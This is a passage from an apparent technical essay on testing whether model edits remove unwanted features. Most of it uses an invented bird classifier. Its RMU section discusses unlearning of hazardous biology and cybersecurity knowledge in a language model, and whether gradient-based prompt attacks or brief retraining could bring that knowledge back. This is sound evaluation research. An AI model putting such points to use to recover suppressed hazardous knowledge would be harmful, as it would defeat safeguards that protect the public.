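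The owner can test this by freezing the edited model's earlier layers and training two new last layers, one on balanced pictures and one on pictures in which the background usually matches the label. If the balanced layer does much better on the exceptions than the edited model did, the model contained useful bird features that it wasn't using. If the biased layer brings back the old errors, the representation still contains enough background information to cause them.

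The reference model should go through the same procedure. Many image classifiers start from a network trained on ImageNet to distinguish many kinds of objects and scenes, so their representations will probably contain background information whatever the owner does later. Finding that information in the edited model doesn't mean the model uses it.

### Reading the background from the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature, here the background, from a model's activations. High probe accuracy can mean that the model uses the background, or that it represents the background without using it. The probe may also be predicting the background from information about the bird. If birds and backgrounds match in 95% of pictures, a probe that detects only the bird will identify the background 95% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of pictures from all four combinations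 of bird and background, that probe's accuracy would be 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use the bird even when the background information in the activations is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. When the classes are separable, a linear classifier trained for long enough with the usual loss converges to the same solution.

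For example, suppose the activations consist of a bird score and a background score. The common pictures are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the exceptions are at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The sign of the background score always identifies the background. A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only that score and has a margin of 1. With weights of about (0.45, 0.89), the margin is 1.34. Training therefore leads to a probe that gives the bird score half as much weight as the background score, although the bird score adds nothing to the probe's accuracy.

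This causes problems for methods that use a probe to remove a feature. Null-space projection removes the probe's direction from the activations, then trains a new probe and repeats the process. After one step in this example, the bird score becomes

0.8 × bird − 0.4 × background

After removal, a last layer that used only the bird score would also depend on the background. A waterbird with a bird score of 1 and a strong water background of 2.5 would get a score of −0.2, so the model would classify it as a landbird, an error the original model didn't make.

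Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in text classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted feature. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted feature was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the feature was correlated with the label, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

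Stopping earlier was not a reliable solution. In the artificial text task, where the label and the feature agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall after several rounds of projection. By then, changing the unwanted feature shifted the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. These experiments also show that accuracy can fall after projection even when the original model didn't use the feature, although some researchers take such a fall as evidence that it did.

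Adversarial removal trains the representation so that a probe can't predict the unwanted feature. On the contradiction task, this reduced reliance on negation words but didn't eliminate it. On two Twitter datasets, where the unwanted features were the writer's gender and race, it made no significant difference. In another experiment, it caused a classifier to start using an unwanted feature that it hadn't used before.

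On the contradiction task, probe accuracy fell only to the level a probe could reach using just the wanted features, which correlate with negation. We would expect this if removal had succeeded, but the classifiers still relied on negation. Kumar and colleagues also prove that two representations can give the same probe accuracy even if only one has lost the feature.

A probe can support the claim that a feature was removed, but can't prove it. The probe may miss a background feature that still affects predictions, or detect one that has no effect on them. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method on a model that doesn't use the unwanted feature. For RCAD, this would mean applying it to a classifier trained on images whose backgrounds are unrelated to their labels, and checking that the classifier doesn't become more reliant on the backgrounds.

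### Retraining the edited model briefly

The fourth test measures how easy the old behaviour is to restore, and it doesn't require finding where the model represents the background. The owner trains a copy of the edited model on a few pictures whose backgrounds match their labels. After each round of training, the owner checks accuracy on the exceptions to see whether the model is starting to rely on the background again.

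Water is easy to recognise, so even a model that never relied on it could learn to from a few dozen biased pictures. The reference model therefore needs retraining with the same pictures and settings. If the edited model's accuracy falls much faster than the reference model's, that would suggest the edit left the old association in the model's weights.

In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, one edited model relearned the forgotten pictures much faster than a retrained model, which suggests that it still held some information about them. Another relearned them much more slowly than the retrained model, which suggests that the edit made the pictures harder to learn than if the model had never seen them.

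The owner could also retrain the model on birds in front of plain grey backgrounds, which can't teach it to associate water with waterbirds. If errors on the exceptions then return while accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't fall, the association was probably still in the weights. If accuracy falls on both, the retraining may have damaged the model.

A feature's slow return doesn't prove that it was removed, because the retraining may have been too weak. The box experiment showed how much the learning rate can affect whether further training changes a model's behaviour. The test should therefore use several learning rates. It should also use several random selections of 50 pictures, since any one selection could give an unusual result.

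### Low confidence in a language model that has unlearned

Developers of language models face the same problem when they try to remove hazardous knowledge. A well-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations towards a fixed random direction when it reads text on the unwanted subject. On other text, it tries to keep the activations as they were. It minimises

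L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + a · E‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h gives the activations at one layer, and h₀ gives the original model's activations at that layer. The text to forget is x_F, and the text to retain is x_R. The random direction is u, c sets how far along u the activations should be, and a sets how much weight to give to retaining other knowledge.

Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, investigated why this works. They assume that successful unlearning moves the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) in the unwanted text to c·u plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the question, and that input contains little information for answering it. The scores for the next token vary randomly around values that don't depend on the question, which explains why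 the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

A fixed input doesn't by itself explain low confidence, because a network could respond to it with the same confident answer every time. The evidence for low confidence comes from an experiment in which Dang and colleagues asked a model 3,260 questions about biology and cybersecurity. For each of 30 tokens per answer, they recorded the highest score the model gave to any possible next token. After RMU, these scores were generally lower and less spread out.

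The highest score is an imperfect measure of probabilistic confidence. Subtracting 5 from every token's score lowers the highest score by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Predictive entropy would measure confidence more directly.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The hazardous questions come from the WMDP benchmark and the general ones from MMLU. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Adaptive RMU is Dang and colleagues' improved version of RMU, which adjusts c to the original size of the activations.

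| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Both versions bring accuracy on the hazardous questions close to guessing, with a small loss of general knowledge. But the procedure changes the weights of only three layers. These accuracies would look the same whether the model had lost the hazardous knowledge or still contained it but its redirected activations no longer reached it.

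Dang and colleagues say RMU erases knowledge and prevents it from resurfacing under attack. They argue that it resists attack because a common type of attack uses gradients to search for an effective prompt, and the fixed activations make those gradients almost zero. This would make the knowledge harder to reach through prompts, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Their main experiments measure the model immediately after unlearning, so they don't show how much knowledge would return after further training.

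Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of the edited one, could in principle address leftover knowledge. If the new network starts from random weights, the only information it can get from the old weights is what affects the outputs it trains on. Distillation takes much more compute than editing a few layers, and the outputs could still carry traces of the unwanted knowledge. The distilled model would need the same relearning test, with a model never trained on the hazardous material as the baseline.

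### Three possible results for the bird classifier

The table returns to the invented classifier and gives three invented results of an edit. All accuracies are in percent.

| Result | Background agrees | Background disagrees | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 96 | 62 | |
| Low confidence only | 95 | 63 | Low confidence on perturbed pictures |
| Better on the exceptions | 95 | 85 | Background still readable from the activations |
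| Better, then worse again | 95, then 95 | 85, then 64 | Second figures follow retraining on 50 pictures |

If the edit only lowers confidence, it has changed the model's response to perturbed pictures and almost nothing else. With 400 exceptions in the test set, the gain from 62% to 63% is only four pictures and could easily be chance. The model's predictions on natural pictures still depend on the background, so the edit has only suppressed the feature, and the classifier's owner should not describe it as fixed.

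An increase from 62% to 85% on the exceptions is much too large to be chance. It is good evidence that the model relies less on the background, although better bird recognition could explain some of it. Testing the same birds on different backgrounds would help separate these explanations. Some of the remaining ten-point gap may also exist because the exceptions are harder pictures. If a reference model scored 90% on the exceptions, the spuriousness score would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.06.

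This improvement still counts even though the background remains readable, because the model can represent water without using it to choose a label. The edit may be good enough for a classifier that nobody will retrain. But it doesn't show that the feature was removed, and the owner would need the retraining test to find out how easily the old behaviour could return.

In the last case, retraining reversed 21 of the 23 points gained on the exceptions. What this means depends on the reference model. If its accuracy fell only from 90% to 86% with the same 50 pictures, the edited model had probably kept most of its old association between water and waterbirds, which the edit had only suppressed. If the reference model fell to 68%, the 50 pictures were enough to teach the association to almost any model. The owner would then have learnt that new data easily biases the classifier, but little about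 how much of the old association the edit had left.

The models in the last two rows have the same accuracies before retraining. A developer who plans to update the classifier with new pictures therefore needs the fourth test even if the first two go well.

### Tests of RCAD itself

Setlur and colleagues do not report any of these four tests on an image classifier trained with RCAD. Their six main datasets have no labels for backgrounds or other spurious features, so even the first test would have needed further work.

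Of the experiments, the linear simulation and the small nonlinear network come closest to testing whether a model relies on the unwanted features. In both, those features were chance noise, and neither tested whether the reliance would return after further training.

Waterbirds would allow a first test of RCAD on backgrounds, since it has labels for all four groups and combines birds and backgrounds from separate sources. The experiment would compare RCAD with standard training, with both starting from the same network. Researchers would also need a way to choose which version of the model to test. Setlur and colleagues used validation accuracy, which could favour a version that relies on backgrounds if the validation pictures are as biased as the training data.

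Researchers could run the background test on the ImageNet model fine-tuned with RCAD without retraining the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* uses a set of ImageNet pictures, grouped into nine broad classes, in which objects appear on random backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 with a new last layer was about 86% accurate on these pictures, compared with 92% when the same kinds of objects appeared on black. Testing the RCAD model and one fine-tuned with the standard loss on both sets of pictures would show whether RCAD makes random backgrounds less misleading.
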